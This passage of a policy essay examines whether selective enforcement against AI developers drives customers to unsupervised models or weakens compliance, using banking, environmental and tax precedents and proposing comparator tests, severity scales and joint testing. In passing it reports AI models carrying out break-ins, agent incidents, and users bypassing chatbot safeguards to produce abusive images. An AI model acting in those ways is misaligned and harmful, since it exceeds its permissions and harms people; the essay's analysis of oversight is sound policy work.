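Customers can move even if the supervised firms stay. In March 2013 US banking agencies published guidance on leveraged loans, loans to companies already deep in debt, often to pay for a takeover. They warned banks that in most industries, debt above six times a borrower's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) would raise concerns. Investment funds and other lenders outside bank supervision could ignore the warning.

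*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks cut these loans only after the agencies published clarifications in November 2014, and that the cuts came mainly from the largest, most closely supervised banks. *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States* also found that supervised banks' share of risky term loans dropped notably after the clarifications.

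Much of the business went to nonbank lenders. Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that these lenders had looser standards, so the move may not have made the loans riskier. But they did find that these lenders began to borrow more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans. A bank that had stopped lending to an indebted company might now be lending to a fund that lent to that company. If the company defaulted, the bank could still lose money, through an indirect exposure that its supervisor could see less clearly.

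The researchers concluded that the guidance had reduced banks' own leveraged lending, but that it was unclear whether the financial system had become safer. In December 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another federal bank supervisor, withdrew the guidance, partly on the grounds that it had pushed this lending beyond supervisors' reach.

Borrowers left more than a year after the agencies published the guidance, when banks understood what supervisors wanted and acted on it. The AI Office has so far mostly asked questions, so if few European customers have moved to unsupervised models since August 2026, that is weak evidence of what they would do after a withdrawal order.

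### One supervisor for Europe's largest banks

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 of the euro area's most important banks, while national authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones. The main criterion for ECB supervision was whether a bank had more than €30 billion in assets.

*The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) found that banks about to come under ECB supervision cut their lending more than banks that would stay with national supervisors. They seem to have wanted more capital relative to their loans before the ECB's first review. The cut in lending might have been temporary.

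*Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Haselmann, Singla and Vig, compared banks after the ECB began supervising some of them. It looked at banks that had lent to the same company, so that differences between borrowers could not explain the results. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against such a loan than banks under a national supervisor. National supervisors had been giving larger banks preferential treatment, and the ECB ended it.

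The ECB treated big banks more strictly and more equally. But particularly risky lending then shifted to smaller banks, which national authorities still supervised. Companies that had borrowed mostly from ECB-supervised banks had lower sales, employment and investment, which suggests that they could not fully replace the lost credit. The big banks' own risk models became less informative, perhaps because a distant supervisor wanted them to be standard.

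AI law has similar dividing lines, such as California's revenue threshold and the AI Act's "systemic risk" class. Strict enforcement above these lines could push some customers to developers just below, which are much easier to overlook than a laboratory in China.

### Seven years with a limit on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets is the closest banking case to an order against a single frontier developer. Employees of the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and abuses in its car loans and mortgages had also come to light. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, its size at the end of 2017, as American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* recounts. No large bank had faced such a limit before. Wells Fargo had to replace four directors within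 the year, improve its governance and risk management, and have an outside party review the improvements.

When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets, the bank's executives expected to meet the conditions for lifting the cap in about a year, and more analysts raised their ratings of the bank in the following months than lowered them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*. The cap lasted more than seven years. The $36 billion is an estimate of the profit Wells Fargo would have made if it had grown in line with its main competitors. For a company with Wells Fargo's revenue, about $82 billion in 2024, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $2.5 billion.

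Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent while Wells Fargo did not grow, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. If Wells Fargo had matched the slowest of them, it would have added about $360 billion in assets. Mergers and the surge in savings during the pandemic would have enlarged its rivals anyway, so not all of their growth came at Wells Fargo's expense.

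Siddharth Vij, a finance researcher who studied the cap, gives a narrower estimate in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025). He says the cap caused Wells Fargo to lose deposits equal to 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits. The bank kept household deposits and let go of larger corporate ones, many of which went to regional banks.

Those regional banks faced lighter rules than the largest banks, but they still had examiners and insured deposits. So even a restriction that lasted seven years seems to have sent many customers to other supervised firms. A lightly supervised rival can still be a worse place for customers to go. Three regional banks failed in the spring of 2023 when depositors with large balances withdrew their money, though this is not evidence that deposits from Wells Fargo had weakened them.

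The cap may have led Wells Fargo to hold riskier assets. During 2018 its assets became slightly riskier on average, while those of other large banks did not, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. Risk-weighted assets (RWA), the regulatory measure of risk, rose from 64.6 to 65.8 percent of the bank's total assets, although their total amount fell because the bank shrank. A bank that is not allowed to grow has a reason to prefer assets that pay more, and those are usually riskier. An AI developer with a limit on its number of users might likewise keep the ones who pay most, such as companies that let AI agents work with little supervision.

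Wells Fargo's controls improved slowly. Its chief executive, Charles Scharf, said fixing the bank's regulatory problems cost $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Unchained Wells Fargo Heads Into 2026 With Fresh Momentum*. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap because the bank had met every condition. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept the rest of the order until March 2026, when it decided after a second outside review that the improvements were effective.

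Meanwhile, other regulators kept finding faults at the bank. For example, a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists a $35 million penalty over the treatment of investment clients, and in 2024 the bank reached an agreement with the OCC over weak money-laundering controls. Nobody can tell how much the bank would have improved without the cap. But the Federal Reserve had published its conditions, so rivals and customers could see what the bank had to do to have it lifted. In October 2024, after a money-laundering investigation, the OCC imposed the same kind of cap on TD Bank's American retail business.

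### How easily could AI customers leave?

Borrowers could leave banks easily because a dollar is worth the same whether a bank or a fund lends it. AI models are less interchangeable. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading ones, so a customer who switched to one would get a worse product for the hardest work in software or research.

For routine work, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions, a model that is some months behind is usually good enough. Open-weight models also catch up with any given frontier capability. Suppose they take six months to match a new frontier model. An order restricting that model one month after its launch would keep its level of capability out of general use for at most five months, and an order that took eight months would start after open-weight models had caught up. In some respects there may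 be no gap. In Anthropic's tests in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that had led to the order against Fable 5.

Customers' security rules also limit movement. In 2025 several governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices, and many companies do not let staff send confidential data to a service in China. These rules matter less for an open-weight model, because a company can run it on its own servers without sending data elsewhere. The model itself could still contain hidden weaknesses, which are hard to detect.

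Open-weight models are free to download, but the largest need several expensive chips to run a single copy, and a business with thousands of employees needs many copies. Most customers would therefore rent the model from a hosting company. Regulators can reach many of these companies because they are American or European. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if officials apply them at the right "chokepoints", and hosting may be a chokepoint for safety rules as well. Kim, Plosser and Santos found something similar in finance, where unsupervised lenders relied on money from supervised banks.

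Liability also favours established developers. A business that buys a model from a large company usually has a contract, a support line and someone to sue. Some developers also promise to cover customers' costs if a copyright owner sues them. A company that downloads a free model and builds a product on it bears more of these risks itself.

Switching AI models, however, takes little work. Many providers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change the model behind a product by editing a few lines of code. Some services send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for it. Countrywide needed an agency's approval to change supervisors, and a company borrowing from a fund had to negotiate a new loan. An AI customer could switch in an afternoon, although a product that depends on how one model behaves would need retesting.

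Most of these obstacles deter honest businesses. Someone planning a cyberattack does not follow an employer's security policy or worry about being sued, so customers' security rules and fear of liability can protect Alder's market share while doing little to prevent deliberate misuse. Only the capability gap and, to a lesser extent, the cost of computing hinder an attacker, who may need just one copy of the model for a few days.

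Only some ordinary customers are therefore likely to move to Chinese or open-weight models. Wells Fargo's depositors had safe and convenient alternatives among supervised banks, and Alder's customers will usually have Birch. If a regulator acts against both developers at once, customers lose that alternative. Enforcing the rules evenly could then send more customers beyond the regulator's reach than enforcing them selectively would. This is the part of ITIF's argument that the evidence from banking supports best. It matters most if the sanction takes the models off the market. If the regulator only requires both developers to run an extra test, customers can keep using their models.

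### What movement would look like in the data

Download counts are the easiest evidence to find but among the least useful, because an engineer may download a model ten times and never use it, and a hosting company may download it once and serve a million people. Figures on how much text each model processes, from hosting companies and the services that choose between models, would measure actual use more closely.

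A rise in the use of open-weight models after an order would not by itself show that the order caused it, as DeepSeek's gains in early 2025 show. Researchers would also need a comparison group that the order did not affect, and there is none for Fable 5 because it was shut down worldwide. A withdrawal limited to the EU would be more informative, since researchers could compare EU users with those in Switzerland, where the model would stay on sale. They would have to allow for people who disguise their location to keep using the model, as many Italians did in 2023.

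It would also help to know which customers had left Alder and whether they came back. If most of them were writing advertisements, Alder could lose a lot of business with little danger to the public. A much smaller group seeking help with software exploits could be more dangerous.

Suppose the Commission withdrew Alder's model, and use of Birch's model then jumped in the EU while use of open-weight models rose no faster there than in Switzerland. Alder's customers would have stayed within the Commission's reach, because it could enforce the same rule against Birch. If the Commission withdrew both models and open-weight use then jumped in the EU but not in Switzerland, ITIF would have the evidence its argument now lacks.

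## Do firms keep investing in compliance when rivals go unpunished?

A regulator's choice of which firms to pursue can affect investment in compliance even if no customers switch firms. Suppose Alder and Birch are rival AI developers subject to the same safety-testing rule. Alder's managers have to set a testing budget before they know how strictly the regulator will enforce the rule, or whether it will ever check Birch. If Birch spends less on testing and isn't punished, Alder's managers may decide to do the same.

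### Paying before the regulator acts

A developer that hires testers and secures its computers cannot get the money back if the regulator never enforces the rule. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why companies often delay spending they cannot recover. A company that waits can see how things turn out and pay only if it has to.

Suppose a rule requires a firm called Alder to build a testing programme, which would cost 40. If the regulator enforces the rule and Alder has no programme, Alder pays a penalty of 60. Alder puts the chance of enforcement at 0.8 and will learn within a year whether the regulator means to enforce the rule. It can build the programme now, ignore the rule, or wait a year and build only if it turns out to need one. Waiting may cost extra, because the regulator could fine Alder for the missing year or because building in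 a hurry is expensive.

| Alder's choice | Expected cost if the chance of enforcement is 0.8 | Expected cost if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, at no extra cost | 32 | 20 |
| Wait, at an extra cost of 15 | 44 | 27.5 |
| Ignore the rule | 48 | 30 |

If Alder estimates the chance at 0.8, it waits when waiting costs nothing extra but builds now when waiting costs more than 10 extra. If it sees the regulator overlook Birch and lowers its estimate to 0.5, building now becomes the most expensive choice in the table.

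An unpunished rival is less likely to make Alder close an existing compliance programme than to deter it from starting one. If running the programme costs 10 a year and closing it risks a penalty of 60, Alder saves money by keeping it as long as the yearly chance of a penalty is above one in six. Selective enforcement should therefore discourage new spending before it cuts existing spending.

Companies that wait to invest in compliance are sometimes right to do so. According to Christoph, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. One of these duties, assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk. A company that had prepared for the original date spent its money 16 months early. The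 deadlines for frontier developers did not change, but their managers may have learned that EU deadlines can slip.

Uncertainty can also make a company do more than the law requires. Suppose Alder has its compliance programme but does not know whether the regulator will consider it good enough. An outside evaluation costs 4 and would lower the chance of a penalty from 0.3 to 0.2, which is worth 6 to Alder, so Alder pays for it even though the law may not require it. If Alder thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will check, the evaluation is worth 3, less than it costs, and Alder cancels it. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that an unclear standard can lead companies to do either more or less than the law requires.

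The websites that dropped outside vendors when the GDPR took effect, and took them back within months, may have gone through both stages.

### What companies knew about penalties on others

A penalty can influence other companies only if they hear about it. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) examines how often they do, using eight serious pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a steel company paid a $9 million penalty, and in another, an asbestos case, the sentence was 41 months in prison. The researchers telephoned firms in the same industries and areas and interviewed the person in charge of environmental compliance at 233 of them, four in five of those they approached.

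Only 42 percent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. But 89 percent remembered a fine on some other company, and 63 percent said that news of such penalties had at some time led their firm to act. Usually the firm had reviewed its programme, though about a third had installed new equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 20 percent had responded to that particular case.

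Fear of a fine explains little of this. Managers who thought violators would probably be caught and fined were no more likely to have acted than those who did not. Most of those who guessed the size of the fine in their industry's case put it at about a tenth of the real figure. Managers who could describe specific cases were more likely to have acted, as were those at larger firms.

The researchers suggest that a penalty against another firm mainly reminds managers to check that their own staff are following the rules, and also reassures firms that pay for compliance that competitors who cheat are punished. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, had a rule of thumb that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as the government caught the 5 percent.

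The survey did not measure reassurance, since nobody asked managers whether they would have spent less if their competitors had escaped punishment. The indirect evidence is that 85 percent thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable, and most of the others who gave a view wanted a harsher one. The managers were also reporting their own firms' good behaviour, with no limit on the period covered.

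If news of fines does reassure firms that their rivals are being held to the rules, AI developers may lose that reassurance faster than the firms in the survey. A small electroplater that hears of a few fines each year can assume that the authorities are catching most cheats, but a frontier developer with a handful of rivals will notice if one of them breaks a rule and goes unpunished.

American pollution law was more than 25 years old at the time of the survey, and the researchers caution that individual penalties may matter more under a new law. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) found in interviews that the overall effect of sustained inspections and enforcement influenced managers in electroplating and chemicals far more than any single penalty did. AI regulators have not had time to make firms expect sustained inspections and enforcement.

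### Fair treatment and the willingness to obey

Managers may also resent unequal treatment, regardless of how it affects their expected costs. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate, in that they felt they ought to obey them, reported breaking fewer laws. The perceived risk of punishment mattered less. People's views of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, even when they lost their case.

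Tyler asked individuals to report their own everyday offences, such as speeding and littering. Companies differ because the people who feel unfairly treated may not set the budget. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite tested whether fair procedure improves compliance in Australian nursing homes. They found that different parts of fair procedure had uneven effects on whether homes later met the standards.

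Experiments with taxpayers are also discouraging. In *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?* (2001), Marsha Blumenthal, Charles Christian and Joel Slemrod describe two letters that Minnesota's tax authority sent to randomly chosen residents. One explained what taxes pay for, and the other said that most people pay what they owe. Neither had a clear effect on reported income overall. If simply reassuring people about other taxpayers had a strong effect, the second letter should have raised reported income more clearly.

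A third letter warned taxpayers that the tax authority would examine their returns closely. People with low and middle incomes then reported more income, but those with high incomes reported less, perhaps because they and their advisers expected to bargain. Frontier developers have large legal departments, so they probably resemble the high-income taxpayers most.

A sense of duty is also hard to separate from fear of being caught. Thornton and colleagues cite research in which taxpayers with a stronger sense of duty also thought they were more likely to be caught. Another study they cite found that, among taxpayers with a similar sense of duty, those who were less afraid of detection complied less. A regulator that is fair but rarely checks anyone is therefore unlikely to get much compliance.

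The research on legitimacy is about the people who have to obey. A regulator can also lose public confidence or lose in court, and a decision that reduces one of these risks can increase the other.

- **Regulated firms** compare themselves with their rivals. A developer that thinks the regulator has singled it out may stop sharing documents voluntarily and send every question to its lawyers.
- **The public** cares more about whether the regulator stops the harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle asks what people can expect in more contested cases if regulators cannot enforce the law in this one. Treating every platform equally leniently would not answer that complaint.
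- **Courts** mostly ask whether the regulator had the power to act and followed the required steps. The Italian fine on OpenAI and Luxembourg's fine on Amazon both failed on such grounds, and neither company won by showing that a rival had escaped.

A regulator can therefore win every case and still lose the firms' cooperation.

### The advantage of staying out of sight

Regulators can more easily act against a developer that publishes its test results and admits its mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and both later had to answer questions from the AI Office. A developer that had the same accident and kept quiet would have avoided those questions as long as nobody found out.

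In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a regulator can make it worthwhile for violators to report themselves. Suppose a violator has a 0.5 chance of paying a penalty of 60, so its expected penalty is 30. If the regulator charges anyone who confesses slightly less than 30, violators will confess. Breaking the rule still costs about 30, so deterrence is almost unchanged, and the regulator no longer has to investigate the firms that came forward.

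Without a discount, a firm that confesses pays the full 60, so nobody confesses. But if the discount cuts the penalty to 10, a firm that gains 30 by skipping its safety work will skip it, confess and keep the remaining 20.

Selective enforcement makes the right discount harder to set. If the regulator watches Birch so little that Birch's chance of a penalty is 0.2, Birch expects to pay 12 by keeping quiet and will not confess if that means paying 30. The offer then attracts firms the regulator already watches but misses the ones it knows least about. The discount also has to be larger because a confession may bring bad publicity and lawsuits.

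The EPA's Audit Policy has taken a similar approach since 1995. A company that finds, promptly reports and corrects its own violation can escape most of the penalty. The agency may still claim whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, so that violators do not gain an advantage over competitors that complied.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that sites were more likely to use the policy to report a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Companies thus reported violations more often when they already felt watched, much as Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts.

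In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from sites that had voluntarily reported violations. Those sites later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified. However, the sites chose whether to report, and managers who volunteer a violation may have been planning improvements anyway.

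Unlike the EPA, the AI Act sets no fixed penalty discount for providers that report their own failures, and failing to report a serious incident can itself break the law. But some lawyers think the Act does not cover testing, and a developer that agrees with them could argue that it need not report accidents during testing.

Much of a developer's safety work falls outside these reports. A developer has to decide what counts as conclusive evidence of safety and when to stop testing, but Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that nothing compels it to disclose these as decisions. If Alder explains why it stopped testing after six weeks, critics can say that it should have tested for eight, while Birch may have stopped after two weeks without telling anyone.

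The AI Office has opened other ways to learn what developers don't disclose. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. These make it riskier to withhold information, but a whistleblower can report only what people inside the company know, so a developer that runs fewer tests will have fewer bad results for anyone to leak.

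### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a small test of whether companies stay in a voluntary scheme when a major rival refuses to join. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

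Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

Thirteen months later, little had changed among the leading developers. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including all six large developers named above. xAI had still signed only one chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot still had not signed. The companies that had left the list were small ones such as Accexible, which was still listed in April.

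Meta does sign other commitments. In August it joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, saw this as a change of heart after Meta's opposition to European rules. In September Meta accepted the White House accord. Its main points are independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Neither commitment requires Meta to follow the Code's measures for the most capable models.

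The Commission had promised signatories extra trust. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that some observers also expected smaller fines for them. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code.

Little public evidence suggests that the Commission has treated Meta more strictly. It chose which companies to ask about copyright based on what they had failed to publish or answer, not on whether they had signed. It did not send safety questions to some developers it already knew well, which may have favoured signatories. Euractiv asked Meta and four rivals whether they had received safety questions, and none replied immediately. The follow-up questions reported since then went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed.

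Both companies had disclosed serious incidents that the Commission would have been negligent not to ask about, so its questions do not show that signing backfired. But a manager at another developer could still conclude from the public record that candour has attracted more official attention than refusing to sign.

Signatories may have an easier standard to meet in some respects. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to ask for less information about energy consumption than the Act does, and the European Ombudswoman raised the discrepancy with the Commission (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). A non-signatory can reduce its paperwork by releasing a genuinely free and open model, which is exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its new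 model, Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The exemption does not apply to models "with systemic risk", so it may not help Meta with its most capable ones.

The leading signatories stayed even though Meta faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign. That counts against the fear that one holdout will cause the others to leave. It is weaker evidence about compliance spending, because a company can remain a signatory while cutting its compliance work.

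### Other reasons to comply

Companies have reasons to comply that do not depend on the regulator. In their study of paper mills, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call it a puzzle that most firms seem to obey pollution rules even though penalties are limited. Thornton and colleagues cite a survey of American environmental lawyers in which 85 percent agreed that breaking the rules hurts a company's public image and 74 percent agreed that it demoralises staff. If these pressures are strong, Alder will keep testing regardless of what happens to Birch.

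Gunningham and colleagues' interviews with chemical companies support this view. The companies worried about their reputations, and most went well beyond what the law required. Frontier developers resemble them in some ways, since they are large, constantly in the news, and dependent on researchers who could work for a rival. Social pressure is weaker elsewhere, and *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines its limits among trucking firms.

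Good conduct improves a developer's reputation only when outsiders can see it. Customers can read a published safety report, but California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, and few buyers could judge how well a developer guards its model against theft. An insurer could demand to see more before selling a policy, and charge careless developers higher premiums. But it would need a way to tell good safety work from bad, a problem the AI Office also has.

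Lawsuits do not require a regulator to choose a target. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions one involving Hugging Face that has already resulted from the incidents with OpenAI's agents. The threat of damages works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. If a catastrophe cost more than the company was worth, its owners would lose no more than they would in a smaller disaster that also bankrupted it. Liability therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

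Unequal enforcement is therefore unlikely to make a well-known developer abandon safety testing. The work most at risk is expensive, hard for outsiders to see and not yet started, such as stronger protection against model theft. If Birch goes without this protection and nobody objects, Alder can postpone it for another year without losing customers.

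## How a safety regime could limit uneven enforcement

By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed several rules that would make it harder for an official to pursue one AI developer and spare its rivals, but none had become law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would require outside audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that would set binding standards.

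On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the Schatz-Warner bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the election. In November, members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). But any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

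### Checking rival models first

A comparator test is meant to stop a regulator from withdrawing Alder's model while Alder's customers move to Birch's model, which has the same fault. When someone reports a way around Alder's safeguards, the regulator's staff try the same technique on Birch's and other leading models, and record the results.

Rival AI models are unusually easy to compare. Universal-Rundle, the plumbing company, would have needed evidence about its rivals' customers to show that the rivals' discounts did the same harm as its own, whereas an engineer can send the same prompts to several public models in an afternoon. The regulator would need a right of access to test rivals' unreleased models.

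The regulator should choose the comparison models in advance. When Anthropic ran its own comparison in June 2026, it listed eight models that could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. Five were older Anthropic models, two were OpenAI's, one was Chinese, and none were from Google, Meta or xAI.

Officials who believe attackers are already using a flaw will not want to wait for tests on other companies' models. The rule could let them act at once and finish the comparison within, say, 72 hours.

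A regulator can also use equal treatment as an excuse for doing nothing. If five leading models share a flaw, each developer can complain that singling it out would be unfair, and the regulator may find it easier to leave all five alone than to fight them. The rule should therefore require the regulator to act against every developer whose model fails, or to publish its reason for sparing one.

The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency findings do not include such a test. If the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for assessing a risk, the department must apply them to the developer concerned before the Secretary makes a finding, but it does not have to apply them to rivals. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a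 textbook but not to a rival's model.

### A shared scale of severity

A comparator test identifies which models have a flaw, but the regulator also has to judge how serious the flaw is. Anthropic's four proposed criteria could help by measuring what a bypass of a model's safeguards adds beyond existing tools, how widely it works, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how fast it responds. A government could use them to decide whether a developer gets a week to fix a problem or must restrict the model immediately.

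The proposal does not specify how to combine the four scores. Suppose a regulator scores each criterion from 1 to 5 and adds the scores. A bypass that gives experts great new powers across many kinds of attack, but takes rare skill to find and use, scores 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12. A well-known trick that works every time but adds nothing to existing tools scores 1 + 1 + 5 + 5, which is also 12. The first is far more dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker. One remedy is to allow an emergency order only if the bypass reaches a minimum score for what it adds to existing tools.

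That criterion has its own weakness. Anthropic would measure the gain from a bypass against widely available tools, including other AI models. If several developers release powerful models with poor safeguards, a bypass of any one of them would score low, because an attacker could use another. The regulator could avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at the tools available on a certain date.

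People also apply scales differently. Computer security experts have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues asked 59 users to rate the same flaws a second time, and 68 percent gave different severity ratings. A scale would therefore narrow an official's discretion but not remove it.

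Critics of industry self-regulation will object that Anthropic is drafting this scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own models it would cover. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked that the government set the standards for advanced AI and that independent audits be mandatory. Developers know more about bypasses than most officials do, so a government scale would probably still start from the companies' draft.

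### Testing every leading developer at once

A regulator that examines one developer at a time leaves the others unexamined in the meantime. The 2009 US bank stress tests are a precedent for examining a whole group at once.

In early 2009, investors did not trust the big banks' accounts. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested all 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two-thirds of US banking assets. Each company estimated its losses for 2009 and 2010 under the same two economic scenarios. In the harsher one, unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts compared the companies' estimates and adjusted them.

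The Federal Reserve published every bank's result on 7 May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program: Overview of Results* (2009). Ten of the 19 banks needed a total of $75 billion more capital, from $0.6 billion for PNC to $33.9 billion for Bank of America. All ten had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. Nine raised what they needed, while GMAC, a car lender, turned to the Treasury for capital.

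No bank could complain that its rivals had escaped the test, and investors could compare the results. Supervisors also gave weak banks time to repair themselves instead of closing them. An AI regulator would need a similar remedy. If four of five leading models failed a safety test, withdrawing all four would send many customers to the fifth or to open-weight models. Giving all four developers the same deadline to fix their models would leave the developers' relative positions much as they were.

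The banks did bargain over their results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Reserve had put Citigroup's shortfall at about $35 billion before the bank's objections helped reduce it to $5.5 billion. A joint test can also be too easy. In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

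Staff are the main cost. The American tests used about eight people per bank for roughly ten weeks. At that rate, testing five frontier developers at the same time would take about 40 people, slightly more than the AI Office's whole safety team in August 2026. The Federal Reserve also had examiners who already knew the banks.

Another difficulty is that developers release models at different times. On 1 March, regulators might test a model that Alder had just launched and one that Birch was about to replace. They could run the test twice a year and require it for each major new model released in between.

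The regulator also needs a clear rule for which companies to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base this rule on a company's spending because they see problems with computing thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a Californian bill of that year. It is also unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Developers could keep their models just under the threshold, and regulators would then spend their time auditing how companies count.

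The FRONTIER Act combines compute and financial thresholds. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those that also meet financial thresholds. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years count as "very large" and must have an independent organisation assess their safety work at least every six months. Because the bill requires both, a developer that spent $20 billion on a powerful model but had little revenue would escape these assessments. The department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

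Warner's earlier bill, from July, would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Senator Warner's office, 2026). This definition would include small but dangerous models, but it would also leave more to officials' judgement, so a company could more plausibly suspect that officials had singled it out.

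### An order that firms cannot exploit

A regulator with too few staff for a joint test can publish a priority order with a date for each developer. Outsiders would then know in June that the team would move from Alder to Birch in September, and the regulator would have to explain itself if it did not check Birch that month.

The drawback is that the last developer on the list knows how long it has before its turn. In the earlier example with five developers, the fifth skipped its safety work for this reason.

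A sealed lottery, in which the regulator draws the order of checks at random and reveals only the next name, would reduce this problem. At the start, each developer faces the average of the five expected penalties (48, 41.2, 35.3, 30.3 and 25.9), which is about 36. That exceeds the gain of 30 from skipping safety work, so all five do the work. After the first check, the average for the remaining four rises to almost 39, because none of them can be a full year from its check. When the regulator opens the sealed list at the end, everyone can see whether it kept to the order.

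The regulator should also announce the approximate dates of the checks, so that it cannot quietly postpone the whole programme.

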